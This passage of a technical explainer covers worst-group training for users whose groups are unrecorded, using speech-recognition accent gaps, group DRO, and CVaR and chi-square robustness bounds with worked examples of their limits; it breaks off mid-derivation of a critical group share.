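# Training for the worst-served group when an AI system's user groups are not recorded

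## Worst-group training and why user groups go unrecorded

Worst-group training is a family of machine learning methods that try to lower a model's error on whichever group of users it serves worst, instead of its average error across all users. Speech recognition is the usual example. Engineers score a speech recognizer by its word error rate, which is the number of words it mistakes, drops or wrongly inserts, divided by the number the speaker said. A recognizer can have a low word error rate across all its users but a high one for speakers of a minority accent. If the developer has never recorded who speaks with which accent, it can't directly measure the difference.

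Such gaps are large, and newer systems have not reliably closed them. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 recognizers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings with known accents, comparing a standard accent in each set with the accent that had the highest average error. The mean gap ranged from 9 percentage points (Irish English against Standard Southern British English) to 26 points (Vietnamese English against Mainstream US English). It shrank significantly over the period in only two of the eight sets. On one list of short test sentences, the error for speakers with an accent from Nkore, a Ugandan language, was 65 points higher with Meta's MMS than with an earlier version of OpenAI's Whisper.

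The usual tests miss much of this. Metzger and colleagues found that only 12 of the 61 evaluations in the developers' own technical reports took accent into account at all. Meta scored MMS on all of Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of volunteers' recordings. Minority accents make up so little of that collection that failure on one would barely change the average.

### How an average hides a group

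The standard notation comes from Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*. A loss is the penalty for one prediction. Risk is the average loss over a population. A group is a set of users who share some trait, and the whole population is a mixture of K groups, where group k makes up a share α_k and has its own risk R_k. The overall risk is then a weighted sum, and the worst-group risk is the largest of its parts:

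R = α₁R₁ + α₂R₂ + … + α_K R_K

R_max = the largest of R₁, …, R_K

Average-loss training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimization or ERM, chooses the model with the lowest average loss on the training data. Most models start from it. Suppose that 80% of a recognizer's users have a majority accent and 20% a minority accent, and that the developer has three models to choose from (the figures are illustrative):

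| Model | Majority error | Minority error | Average error | Worst-group error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 30% | 10% | 30% | 25 points |
| B | 10% | 14% | 10.8% | 14% | 4 points |
| C | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% | none |

Average-loss training picks model A because its average error, 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 30 = 10%, is lower than model B's. Model B would more than halve the minority's error, but it would raise the majority's by five points, and at these shares one point of majority error counts as much as four points of minority error. The smaller the minority, the less its error counts and the lower model A's average. If the minority made up 2% of users, model A's average would fall to 5.5% while minority speakers' error stayed at 30%. The developer also cannot infer the minority's error from the average, because with a 20% minority, an average of 10% is compatible with any minority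 error from zero to 50%.

The worst-served group can also change from model to model. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) compared four commercial recognizers on speakers from the US Pacific Northwest. Google's error rate was highest for African American speakers (26%, against 16% for Caucasian Americans), while IBM's was highest for ChicanX speakers (35%, against 21% for Caucasian Americans). A developer who chooses one group to protect in advance may therefore miss the group their model serves worst.

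### What a developer may know about its users

Some developers have a group label for every training example. They can compute each group's loss during training and act on it.

Others have labels for only a small sample. *Safe Fairness Guarantees Without Demographics in Classification* (Barrainkua, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that need group labels only in the validation data, the examples a developer sets aside to compare versions of a model. Such a sample is seldom random. Common Voice invites its volunteers to give their age, sex and accent but accepts recordings from people who give none of these (Mozilla Common Voice, *Why metadata matters*). The March 2026 English release has 99,724 speakers. According to the counts in *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* (Mozilla Common Voice, 2026), at most 23% of them named an accent and 21.9% declared a gender. Those who declared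 a gender had recorded about 72 clips each and the rest about 13, so the labels come disproportionately from the more active volunteers.

A developer without labels can also infer them from proxies, such as a postcode, a first name or the output of a second model trained to guess the trait. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) warn in their survey, *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, that the developer may overstate or understate the bias if the proxy tracks the trait poorly. Barrainkua and colleagues object on ethical and legal grounds, because the developer ends up building a classifier to predict people's sensitive traits.

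Finally, some groups are never recorded. The developer has no label for them in training, validation or monitoring after release, and does not guess at one. This case is harder than most published experiments, where researchers hide the group labels from the training method but keep them to score the result.

User groups may go unrecorded because the law forbids collecting the data. *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, by Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues, notes that US credit rules bar lenders from asking applicants about race, religion, national origin or sex, with exceptions for testing compliance with fair-lending law. Wang and colleagues point to limits set by the EU's data protection regulation. However, an amendment to the EU AI Act, in force since 27 July 2026, lets developers process sensitive data under safeguards when they strictly need it to find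 and correct bias, according to two legal briefings, IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Privacy gives developers another reason not to ask and users a reason not to answer. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) gives the example of sexual orientation, where people who volunteer an answer are unlikely to be typical of those who do not.

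A group can also go unrecorded because nobody has thought to name it. Common Voice's English accent counts have rows for Scottish, Bermudan and South Atlantic English, but none for Vietnamese, Korean or Nkore English, three of the accents on which Metzger and colleagues found that the recognizers did worst. Speakers with those accents can answer every question on Mozilla's form and still be counted under "Other", so neither more disclosure nor a more permissive law would help them.

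### Max-min fairness and parity

Max-min fairness means making the worst-off group as well off as possible. Lahoti and colleagues define it formally as choosing, among all available models, the one whose lowest group utility is highest, where utility is some measure of accuracy. In terms of loss, this means minimizing R_max. The idea comes from the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, under which we judge a social arrangement by how its worst-off members fare. Philosophers dispute whether the worst-off should have such absolute priority.

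Unlike max-min fairness, parity requires some statistic, such as the error rate or the loan approval rate, to be equal across groups. In the table above, max-min fairness selects model B, while parity selects model C, which is worse than B for both groups.

Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020) show in *Minimax Group Fairness* that a max-min model is always at least as good for every group as any model from the same class that equalizes error. If every group has error g under the equal-error model, then g is also that model's worst-group error. The max-min model has the lowest worst-group error available, so none of its groups can have an error above g. Equalizing error can therefore require a developer to raise the error of groups that are easy to predict without helping anyone else. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) call this "levelling down" in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*.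 In cancer screening, it would mean missing more cancers in the group the system serves well.

The two aims are easy to confuse, even in the technical literature. Wang and colleagues present "Rawlsian fairness", a name for the max-min aim, as minimizing the variance of utility between groups, which is a measure of parity. A model with a 30% error for every group has zero variance, so their formula would rank it equal to model C and above model B.

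Max-min fairness depends only on the worst group's outcome, so with three groups, errors of 14%, 13% and 2% score the same as errors of 14%, 3% and 2%. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) breaks such ties by minimizing the highest group error, then the second highest, and so on. Diana and colleagues instead set a ceiling on every group's error and minimize overall error within that limit. Both methods require knowing which groups there are.

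### Group DRO, the method for recorded groups

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) trains a model against the worst distribution in a chosen set of distributions near the observed data. That set determines what the training protects. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) uses every possible mixture of the recorded groups. The worst mixture puts all its weight on the group with the highest loss, so this version, called group DRO, minimizes worst-group risk. It needs a group label for each training example but none at prediction time, so a speech recognizer trained this way can be used without knowing the speaker's accent.

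The algorithm keeps a weight q_g for each group, with the weights summing to one. At each step it computes the group losses L_g and updates the weights:

q_g ← q_g · exp(ηL_g) / Σ_h q_h · exp(ηL_h)

Here η sets how fast the weights change. The algorithm then adjusts the model to reduce the weighted loss and repeats. If two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.05 and 0.30, then with η = 1 their weights after one step are about 0.44 and 0.56. In practice η is far smaller, so the shift builds up over many steps, until improving the neglected group is the best way to reduce the weighted loss.

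Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds so that most waterbirds appear over water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. Average-loss training reached 97.3% accuracy on new images overall and 60.0% on the worst group. Group DRO with ordinary settings raised worst-group accuracy to 76.9%. But on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits sorted by hair color in which blond men are rare, worst-group accuracy stayed at 41.1%. This is because a large neural network can fit its training examples almost perfectly, which brings every group's training loss close to zero and leaves almost no difference in loss for setting the group weights.

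The remedy was to keep the network from fitting the training data so closely. With early stopping, group DRO reached 86.0% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group and 88.3% on the worst CelebA group, though its average accuracy was three to four points lower than that of ordinary average-loss training. By contrast, the worst-group accuracy of average-loss training on Waterbirds fell to 6.7% with early stopping.

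Results in speech are more mixed. Swain, Maji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair ASR For Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning*, fine-tuned existing recognizers on English conversations labeled with 26 accents. On the largest Whisper model, group DRO did worse than average-loss training, with a word error rate averaged over accents of 33.3% against 26.7% and a wider gap between the best and worst accents. On Meta's medium-sized SeamlessM4T, group DRO did much better, at 26.8% against 40.5%. For Whisper, combining group DRO with average-loss training and two other objectives gave the lowest average error at every model size.

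Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025), in *CTC-DRO*, found that group DRO can prioritize the wrong group, even with correct group labels, when the loss is not comparable between groups. They trained speech recognizers on several languages at once, using a common speech loss that tends to grow with the length of a recording. The Spanish recordings were long, so Spanish had a high loss and group DRO gave it a large weight, although it was among the languages the model transcribed best. Their corrected version matches recordings by length and slows the growth of the weights, and it cut the error of the worst-served language by up to 47.1%.

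### The premises that replace the labels

Without labels, a developer cannot compute R_max at all, let alone minimize it. Methods for unrecorded groups fall back on what is visible, chiefly the loss on each example. They give more weight to examples with high loss, in the expectation that many of them come from a badly served group. That expectation, and the use of the resulting model, rest on premises about the data and the users:

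- Each group to be protected makes up at least a minimum share, written α, of the data. Hashimoto and colleagues derive a bound on every such group's risk from this share, but the developer has to assume a value for it.
- The group's errors stand out from noise. A mislabeled example also has a high loss. Lahoti and colleagues therefore look for "computationally identifiable" errors, meaning errors in regions that a chosen class of functions can pick out from the inputs and outcome labels.
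- The loss measures the harm to the user. The Spanish recordings show how a loss can mislead even when the developer knows every group.
- The developer can choose settings and a final model without group labels. Lahoti and colleagues chose theirs by overall performance, which need not favor the model that is best for the worst-off group.
- The groups persist. Users who meet too many errors may leave, and a system retrained on the data of those who remain sees less of the group each time. Hashimoto and colleagues point out that once a group's share approaches zero, no algorithm can control its risk.

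## How a minimum group size yields a guarantee for unnamed groups

Suppose a speech recognizer has 100 users, and its developer knows that 20 of them belong to a minority but not which 20. The minority's average loss cannot be higher than the average loss of the 20 users with the highest losses. The developer can compute this upper bound from the losses alone and train the model to lower it. Most training methods for unrecorded groups start from this bound.

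### The cap on a group's weight

Write P for the distribution of all examples, P_k for the distribution of examples from group k, and P_rest for everything else. The data are a mixture:

P = α_k P_k + (1 − α_k) P_rest

Neither part of the mixture can be negative, so P(z) is at least α_k P_k(z) for every example z. Dividing gives a limit on how much more common an example can be within the group than in the data as a whole:

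w(z) = P_k(z) / P(z) ≤ 1/α_k

In the example, each minority user makes up 1/20 of the minority and 1/100 of all users, so w is 5, which is 1/0.2. For everyone else w is zero. The group's risk is then an average over all the data in which each example's loss ℓ(z) counts w(z) times:

R_k = E[w(z) ℓ(z)], where 0 ≤ w(z) ≤ 1/α_k and E[w(z)] = 1

Here E means the average over P. The developer does not know the weights w, but can find the highest value this average could take under any weights that satisfy the two conditions. To reach it, one gives the full weight of 1/α_k to the highest losses until the weights average one. The result is the average loss of the worst α_k fraction of examples, a quantity known as conditional value at risk, or CVaR. The group's true weights are one of the permitted choices, so its risk cannot be higher. Lowering α raises the cap and permits more choices, so CVaR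 can only rise. For any α no larger than the group's share, therefore:

R_k ≤ CVaR at α_k ≤ CVaR at α

The developer needs to know only a lower limit on the group's share. The argument applies to each group separately, so the number of groups and any overlap between them do not matter. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) apply it to cases where a person may belong to several groups, such as women and White people, or to none.

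CVaR can also be written with a threshold η:

CVaR at α = the minimum over η of { η + (1/α) E[(ℓ − η)₊] }

The subscript plus means that negative values count as zero. For any threshold η and any permitted weights w, the weighted average loss is η + E[w(ℓ − η)], which can't exceed the expression in braces because no weight is above 1/α. This bound is reached when η is the loss at the edge of the worst α fraction.

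A training program can take a small batch of examples and update the model on the α fraction with the highest loss. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) shows that the CVaR of a batch of n examples is on average too low, by an amount that shrinks at least as fast as 1/√(αn). In the paper's experiments on digit images and ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, this error was negligible even with batches of about ten.

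### One problem for every possible group

No lower ceiling can hold for every group above a given size. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, point out that CVaR at α is exactly the expected loss of the worst subpopulation that makes up at least α of the data. The 20 worst-served users have that average loss, though they may have nothing else in common.

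In *Blind Pareto Fairness and Subgroup Robustness*, Martinez, Bertran and colleagues (2020) apply this to training. They look for the model with the lowest worst-group risk when the population can be divided in any way into groups that each make up at least a minimum share of it. They prove that the lowest achievable worst-group risk is the same as if there were only two groups, a high-risk one and everyone else.

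The proof fixes a model and finds the division that makes its worst-group risk highest, which fills one group with the highest losses until it reaches the minimum share. No other group can have a higher average loss, so it doesn't matter how the remaining people divide, as long as each group meets the minimum share. With five groups and a minimum of 20%, for example, the high-risk group leaves 80% for the other four, which is just enough. With a minimum of 25%, five separate groups could not exist. Because the number of groups doesn't affect the result, the developer has to specify only the minimum share. When that share is at most one half, the developer needs to consider only a high-risk group of exactly that size.

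A developer with group labels could train for only the groups that exist, and might reach a lower worst-group risk than a developer who has to protect every possible group. Martinez and colleagues bound the difference with two quantities that need no labels: the lowest CVaR that any available model achieves and the lowest average risk that any available model achieves. The model trained without labels has a worst-group risk no higher than the lowest CVaR, and no available model can have a worst-group risk below the lowest average risk. If the lowest CVaR is 0.5 and the lowest average risk is 0.3, the lack of labels raises the worst-group risk by at most 0.2.

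### The chi-square version

Hashimoto and colleagues use a different limit on the weights. Instead of capping each one, they limit how far the weights depart from 1 on average. Their measure is the chi-square divergence between P and a reweighted distribution Q:

D(Q‖P) = E[(w − 1)²], where w = Q/P

The distributions whose divergence from the data is at most r form a "ball" of radius r. The robust risk, R_dro(r), is the highest expected loss under any distribution in the ball. If the ball contains P_k, the robust risk is at least R_k. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that this bound holds for every group with a share of at least α when the radius is (1/α − 1)². Their proof uses the earlier cap on w. If w lies between 0 and 1/α, and α is at most one half, then w differs from 1 by at most 1/α − 1.

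A smaller ball, of radius 1/α − 1, is enough. The weights average one, so E[(w − 1)²] equals E[w²] − 1. No weight exceeds 1/α, so E[w²] is at most (1/α) E[w], which is 1/α. The divergence is therefore at most 1/α − 1. At α = 0.2, this radius is 4 instead of 16. Covering the 20 minority users among 100 takes the full radius of 4, because a fifth of the users have weight 5 and the rest have weight 0, which gives a divergence of 0.2 × 4² + 0.8 × 1² = 4.

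The larger radius still gives a valid ceiling, but it makes the training more cautious than the developer intended. If the developer enters α = 0.2, the published formula gives a radius of 16. When each user either belongs to a group or doesn't, a group with share s has a divergence of 1/s − 1, so a ball of that radius includes groups with shares as small as 1/17, or about 6%. This is less than a third of the 20% minimum the developer chose.

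Later work has kept the published radius. *Fairness in Survival Analysis with Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) uses it for models that predict the time until an event such as death. *DORO* and *Contextures* (2025), which define the divergence with an extra factor of one half, use the equivalent value and prove that the two ceilings come in a fixed order:

R_max ≤ CVaR at α ≤ R_dro

The same order holds with the smaller radius because any weights that CVaR permits also satisfy E[(w − 1)²] ≤ 1/α − 1. CVaR is therefore always at least as close to the worst-group risk as the chi-square ceiling is.

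The chi-square risk has a threshold form too:

R_dro(r) = the minimum over η of { η + √(1 + r) · √E[(ℓ − η)₊²] }

Examples with a loss below η get zero weight. Above η, an example's weight is proportional to how far its loss exceeds η, whereas CVaR gives all examples above its threshold the same weight. At α = 0.2, the multiplier √(1 + r) is 2.24 with the smaller radius and 4.12 with the larger. Hashimoto and colleagues give a multiplier of 5.74, which follows from the definition with the factor of one half, so their upper bound is looser but still valid.

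To train a model, they fix η, minimize the average of (ℓ − η)₊² by ordinary gradient descent, and then search over η. Any η gives a valid ceiling, though a poor choice weakens the guarantee. They preferred the chi-square ball to others because it was easy to optimize and worked better in their tests.

In one of their examples, the task is to choose a single number close to everyone's value. 90% of people have values around −1, and 10% have values around 1. The loss is the distance to the chosen number. Average-loss training chooses about −1, which leaves the minority with a loss of about 2. The robust method, as intended, chooses a number close to 0, the number that minimizes the loss of whichever group is worse off.

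Dropping the low losses may leave people below the threshold worse off than necessary, because the model's performance on them does not enter the objective. Martinez and colleagues avoid this by giving every example at least a small positive weight. They compared their method, Blind Pareto Fairness, with that of Hashimoto and colleagues on the UCI Adult data, a set of US census records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. With a minimum share of 25%, Blind Pareto Fairness classified 65.0% of White people and 69.7% of Black people correctly, compared with 57.4% and 59.4% for the method of Hashimoto and colleagues. With a minimum share of 40%, both methods reached 80.2% and 88.0%.

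### When the ceiling is close to the group's risk

How near CVaR comes to the minority's actual risk depends on how the losses fall within each group. The table shows three possible patterns for the 100 users, of whom 20 are in the minority (the figures are illustrative):

| Pattern of losses | Majority risk | Minority risk | Average risk | CVaR at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even: 0.2 for every majority user, 0.8 for every minority user | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.8 |
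| Mixed: ten users in each group have loss 1; the others have 0.086 (majority) or 0.6 (minority) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 1 |
| Scattered: a fifth of each group has loss 1; everyone else has 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 1 |

In the even pattern, the 20 highest losses belong to the 20 minority users, so CVaR equals the minority's risk. Training on the worst fifth is then the same as training on the minority. Hashimoto and colleagues expect their own ceiling to be tight when losses differ much more between groups than within them, as they do here.

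In the mixed pattern, both group averages are unchanged, but CVaR rises to 1. Half of its weight falls on ten majority users and half on ten minority users. The other ten minority users get no weight, although their loss of 0.6 is about seven times that of most majority users. A developer who sees only the losses cannot detect this.

The scattered pattern poses the biggest problem for the method. Both groups have a risk of 0.36, less than half the worst-group risk in the even pattern. But CVaR is 1, compared with 0.8 in the even pattern. If the two patterns came from two models, a developer minimizing CVaR would choose the one with the even pattern, which serves the minority far worse.

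The inequality R_k ≤ CVaR therefore holds for any loss, any group with a share of at least α, and any model, including the one in the last row. It does not guarantee that the model with the lowest CVaR has the lowest worst-group risk, or that lowering one will lower the other. Both depend on whether the highest losses come from the group. The inequality also applies to each data set separately. A large neural network that fits its training examples almost perfectly has a CVaR near zero on them, which limits every such group's loss on those examples but not on new ones. For new users, the developer has to estimate CVaR on data the model has not trained on.

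Minimizing a loose ceiling can still produce the right model. Duchi and Namkoong consider several groups whose values have different centers but the same amount of random variation, and a model that has to choose one point for all of them. As α falls toward zero, the point that minimizes CVaR moves from the overall mean to the point that is best for the worst-off group. CVaR meanwhile grows without limit, because it includes ever more extreme cases. Since the variation is the same in every group, it raises the ceiling for all of them without pulling the solution toward any one.

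Martinez and colleagues examined the high-risk group that their method found in Adult, a real data set, with the minimum group size set at 40% of the data. Black people made up 6.4% of that group, compared with 9.6% of the whole data set, while people earning more than $50,000 made up 39%, compared with 24%. Anyone hoping to protect Black people as a group would therefore have been relying on a ceiling set mostly by other people.

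In *DORO*, Zhai and colleagues tested whether lowering the ceiling also helps known groups. They hid the group labels during training but used them to choose settings and the final model, which a developer with unrecorded groups could not do. On the CelebA portraits, worst-group accuracy rose from 53.9% with average-loss training to 66.4% with CVaR and 67.8% with the chi-square version, while average accuracy fell from 95.0% to 82.8% and 83.9%. On a set of online comments labeled as toxic or not, worst-group accuracy was 64.6% with average-loss training, 63.9% with CVaR and 65.6% with the chi-square version, differences too small to rank the methods. On COMPAS, a set of criminal records used to predict reoffending, both methods did slightly worse than average-loss training. The researchers attribute the poor results to outliers such as mislabeled examples.

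### Why the method fails for plain error rates

When each prediction is simply right or wrong, the loss is 0 or 1, and the worst α fraction is easy to describe. If the overall error rate is below α, the worst fraction contains every error plus some correct predictions. If the error rate is α or more, it contains nothing but errors. So, as Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, show:

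CVaR at α = the smaller of 1 and (error rate / α)

With 10% error and α = 5%, the ceiling is 100%, which any model would satisfy. The chi-square ceilings are higher still. For a minimum share of 20%, they work out as follows:

| Overall error | CVaR | Chi-square, radius 4 | Chi-square, radius 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 30% | 58% |
| 5% | 25% | 49% | 92% |
| 10% | 50% | 70% | 100% |
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

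A developer would need an overall error of 2% to guarantee every group of that size an error of at most 10%, even using the tightest of these ceilings.

For a fixed α, the formula depends only on the overall error rate, which is a worse problem than the high ceilings. It means that CVaR ranks models exactly as average-loss training does until CVaR reaches 100%. If each prediction is counted as right or wrong, the three illustrative recognizers from the table in the introduction have average errors of 10% for model A, 10.8% for B and 15% for C, so their CVaR at 20% is 50%, 54% and 75%. A developer minimizing CVaR would choose model A, whose minority error is 30%, over model B, whose minority error is 14%.

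Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved for a family of divergences that includes chi-square that, as long as a model's robust error is below 100%, it has a lower robust error than another model exactly when it has a lower average error. This happens because the worst-case weighting can put more weight on any individual example. It puts more on the examples the model gets wrong, so the robust error depends only on the number of errors, not on who experiences them.

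Developers usually train on a surrogate loss instead of the error rate. The error rate changes in jumps, so small adjustments to the model mostly leave it unchanged, and gradient descent cannot use it. The most common surrogate is the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 40% and one that gives it 1% may both be wrong, but their log losses are 0.9 and 4.6. These differences in loss between wrong answers let robust training produce a different model from average-loss training.

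Robust training can produce a different model without producing a fairer one. Hu and colleagues show that, for binary classification, any solution of robust training is also a solution of average-loss training with a "steeper" loss, one that penalizes large mistakes more heavily. Under mild conditions, minimizing the steeper loss still leads toward the most accurate classifier for the training data as a whole, but with more sensitivity to outliers. They conclude that robust training does more harm than good in classification. That conclusion is too broad given the CelebA results above, where robust training raised worst-group accuracy by more than 12 points, although those experiments used group labels to choose the model.

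A surrogate loss does not tighten the guarantee on errors, either. In a two-way choice, every mistake has a log loss of at least 0.69, so dividing the CVaR of the log loss by 0.69 also gives a ceiling on any large group's error rate. But this ceiling is never lower than the one computed directly from the errors.

### Limiting the freedom of the weights

Hu and colleagues propose restricting the weights so that those of examples in the same category rise or fall together. They tested this with linear models on four data sets in which each label covered several subcategories, such as different digits within one class, and measured the error under the worst reweighting of the subcategories. Robust training without the subcategories did worse than average-loss training on all four sets, though the difference on handwritten digits was small (23.2% against 22.6%). Training with weights tied to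 the subcategories did better on all four, reducing the error on digits to 19.9% and on a set of satellite images from 62.1% to 50.5%. However, someone has to supply the categories. A developer can use outcome labels or the time and place of collection, but these help an unrecorded group only if they happen to coincide with it.

SPECTRE, a method by Barrainkua and colleagues, restricts the worst case without naming categories. It considers only distributions in which the averages of certain features stay close to their averages in the training data. These distributions need not be reweightings of the training examples, and the method minimizes the error rate directly instead of a surrogate. On American Community Survey data from 20 US states, SPECTRE had the highest average worst-group accuracy of the methods compared, including some that used group labels, and its results varied least. Its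 guarantee applies only to the distributions it considers, so whether it covers a particular unrecorded group depends on the chosen features as well as the group's size.

Another solution is to make the losses less all-or-nothing. Zhai and colleagues do this in *Boosted CVaR Classification* by training several models and picking one at random for each prediction. Suppose five models are each 90% accurate, and no two of them misclassify the same example. Then half of the examples have a one-in-five chance of an error, and the other half have none. CVaR at 10% is 20%, compared with 100% for any single model. The average error is still 10%, but the random choice spreads it over more examples, so no group with a share of at least 10% can have an expected error above 20%.

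A developer who knows which recordings come from the same user can get a similar effect without random choice, by averaging each user's errors before looking for the worst-served fifth. Each loss is then a user's average error, which can fall between 0 and 1, instead of the error on a single prediction. If every speaker had exactly the error rate of their group, the CVaR of the three recognizers at 20% would be 30% for model A, 14% for B and 15% for C. These are their true worst-group errors, so the developer would choose model B. With only one short recording per user, each average would again be 0 or 1, and the developer would again choose model A.

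## When a group is too small to be protected

CVaR at α is a guaranteed upper limit on a group's risk only if the group makes up at least α of the data. Suppose a developer sets α at 20%, five of 100 users have a loss of 1, and everyone else has a loss of 0.2. The worst fifth consists of those five users and 15 others, so CVaR is 0.4. If the five users make up one group, that group's risk is 1, which is two and a half times the CVaR.

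If no loss is negative, a weaker limit still holds. A group whose share s is below α has a risk of at most α/s times the CVaR, which in this case is 4 × 0.4 = 1.6. For a group a tenth of the minimum size, the limit is ten times the CVaR. When the loss is an error rate, that is usually above 100%, so the limit excludes no possible error rate.

Such a group may still benefit from the training, because its members' high losses attract extra weight. Duchi and Namkoong trained classifiers on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, replacing up to 10% of them with typed digits. In the version they report in most detail, the chi-square ball contained any group with a share of about 1% or more. With a typed share of 0.1%, robust training still lowered the error on typed digits from 12.1% to 10.4%. But the benefit was uneven at these sizes. With a typed share of 0.17%, the error fell from 19.0% to 10.8%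 on nines and rose from 6.9% to 7.2% on threes. Adding typed digits helped more than changing the training method. At a share of 1%, average-loss training had an error of 6.0%.

### Why the data do not reveal α

A developer can't work out α from the losses, because the same losses fit groups of many sizes. If 20 of 100 users have a high loss, they may form one group, or two groups of ten with unrelated accents. They may also belong to a group of 50 whose other members have lower losses, or have nothing in common.

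The developer also cannot choose α by trying several values and keeping the one with the lowest ceiling. CVaR never falls when α falls, so this method would always favor α = 1, which is average-loss training. Duchi and Namkoong call the right choice of robustness set an important open question.

*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) starts from the highest average loss the developer would accept, rather than from an assumed minimum group size. It then estimates α\*, the smallest group size for which the model stays within that loss. Suppose a model gives 20% of users a loss of 0.8 and the rest 0.2, and the acceptable loss is 0.5. CVaR at α is then 0.2 + 0.12/α for any α of at least 20%, and it falls to 0.5 at α = 40%. The developer can therefore report that every group with at least 40% of users has an acceptable average loss, but would still not know whether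 the users include a smaller group that matters. The estimate is also less reliable for small groups, because the paper's bound on its error grows as α approaches zero.

Choosing α is therefore partly a decision about how small a group the developer is prepared to leave out.

### A share of what?

The minimum share refers to whatever the training objective averages over. That is usually examples, such as recordings or queries, and seldom people. Suppose a group has 5% of a system's users, and each of them sends a quarter as many queries as other users do. Its share of the queries is

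(0.05 × 0.25) / (0.05 × 0.25 + 0.95 × 1) = 0.0125 / 0.9625 ≈ 1.3%

A developer who sets α at 2%, knowing that every group of interest has at least 5% of users, could be wrong about the training data, because a group's share of the data can be much smaller than its share of users. In Common Voice, about a fifth of English speakers declared a gender, and they supplied about three-fifths of the clips.

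If the developer can link queries to users, averaging each user's losses before computing CVaR restores the group's share to 5%. But averages over few queries are noisy. Having a quarter as many queries doubles the standard error of a user's average, so users with few queries will tend to fill the worst fraction partly by chance.

A group's share of the training data can also differ from its share of the people who later use the system. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) simulated this with TabPFN, a pretrained model that makes predictions for a table's rows by comparing them with labeled examples. Two minority groups each made up 25% of the test data but only 5% of the training data, so a developer would have needed an α of 5% or less to include either one in a guarantee. TabPFN's accuracy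 averaged about 66% across the four groups but was about 31% on the worst one.

*The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) distinguishes a group's share of the sample from the weight given to its welfare in the objective. A developer can collect extra data from a known group to measure its error more precisely without giving that group more weight. If the group is unrecorded, the developer doesn't know whose data to collect.

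### Groups defined by several traits

People who share one trait may be numerous while those who share several are few. The table supposes four independent traits, each held by 20% of people, and a data set with one example from each of 10,000 people:

| Traits a member must hold | Share of people | Members in 10,000 | Standard error of a 20% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 2,000 | 0.9 points |
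| Two | 4% | 400 | 2 points |
| Three | 0.8% | 80 | 4.5 points |
| Four | 0.16% | 16 | 10 points |

A minimum share of 2% covers each pair of traits but no set of three. Among the 16 people who hold all four, a true error rate of 20% could easily be measured as 10% or 30%. Reducing the standard error to 2 points would take 400 members, which requires a data set of 250,000 people. Real traits are rarely independent, so the group could be as large as 20% of the population if the four tend to occur together, or empty if they tend to exclude each other.

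Whether the ceiling covers a group depends only on the group's size. Four yes-or-no traits define 80 overlapping groups, since a definition can require, exclude or ignore each trait, but even two traits can produce small groups. *Alpha and Prejudice* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2024) divided each of four standard data sets into four groups by two yes-or-no traits, such as gender and race. The smallest group in each data set ranged from 2.74% of the law school records to 9.46% of the COMPAS criminal records.

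A model's performance on a small group is hard to measure even when the groups are recorded. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) tested methods of training for the worst-served group on clinical predictions for patient subpopulations. None consistently did better than training to minimize average loss. Some subpopulations had so few patients and medical events that the study may have lacked the statistical power to detect differences.

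### What a lower minimum costs

Lowering α to cover smaller groups raises the ceiling. For a model with a 5% error rate, the ceiling rises from 25% at α = 20% to 100% at α = 5%.

The training also relies on fewer examples. The worst 2% of 10,000 examples is 200. When Li and colleagues trained on batches of 128 law school records, the worst 2.74% of each batch was three records. With n examples and α set to 1/n, CVaR equals the single highest loss, and one mislabeled recording could determine the whole model.

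Outliers get a larger share of the weight as α falls. If 2% of examples are mislabeled and have the highest losses, they make up a tenth of the worst 20% but all of the worst 2%. *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) tests a method on simulated patient survival times, with a 90% majority, an 8% minority and 2% outliers. With α at 10%, test performance fluctuated widely during training. It became stable once the method also discounted the 5% of the data it rated most likely to be contaminated. The model then correctly ranked about 70% of comparable pairs in the worse-served group by survival time, compared with about 55% for a standard survival model.

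#### The size at which guessing becomes optimal

Below a certain group size, the model with the lowest worst-group risk makes the same prediction for every input. Martinez and colleagues prove this for the log loss and for the Brier score, which is a squared error on predicted probabilities.

Consider a yes-or-no outcome that can differ between people with identical inputs. For each input, take everyone with the rarer outcome and an equal number of people with the more common one. Within the resulting group, the inputs carry no information about the outcome, so no model can do better than to give both outcomes a probability of 50%. The size of this group is

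critical share = 2 × E[probability of the rarer outcome, given the input]

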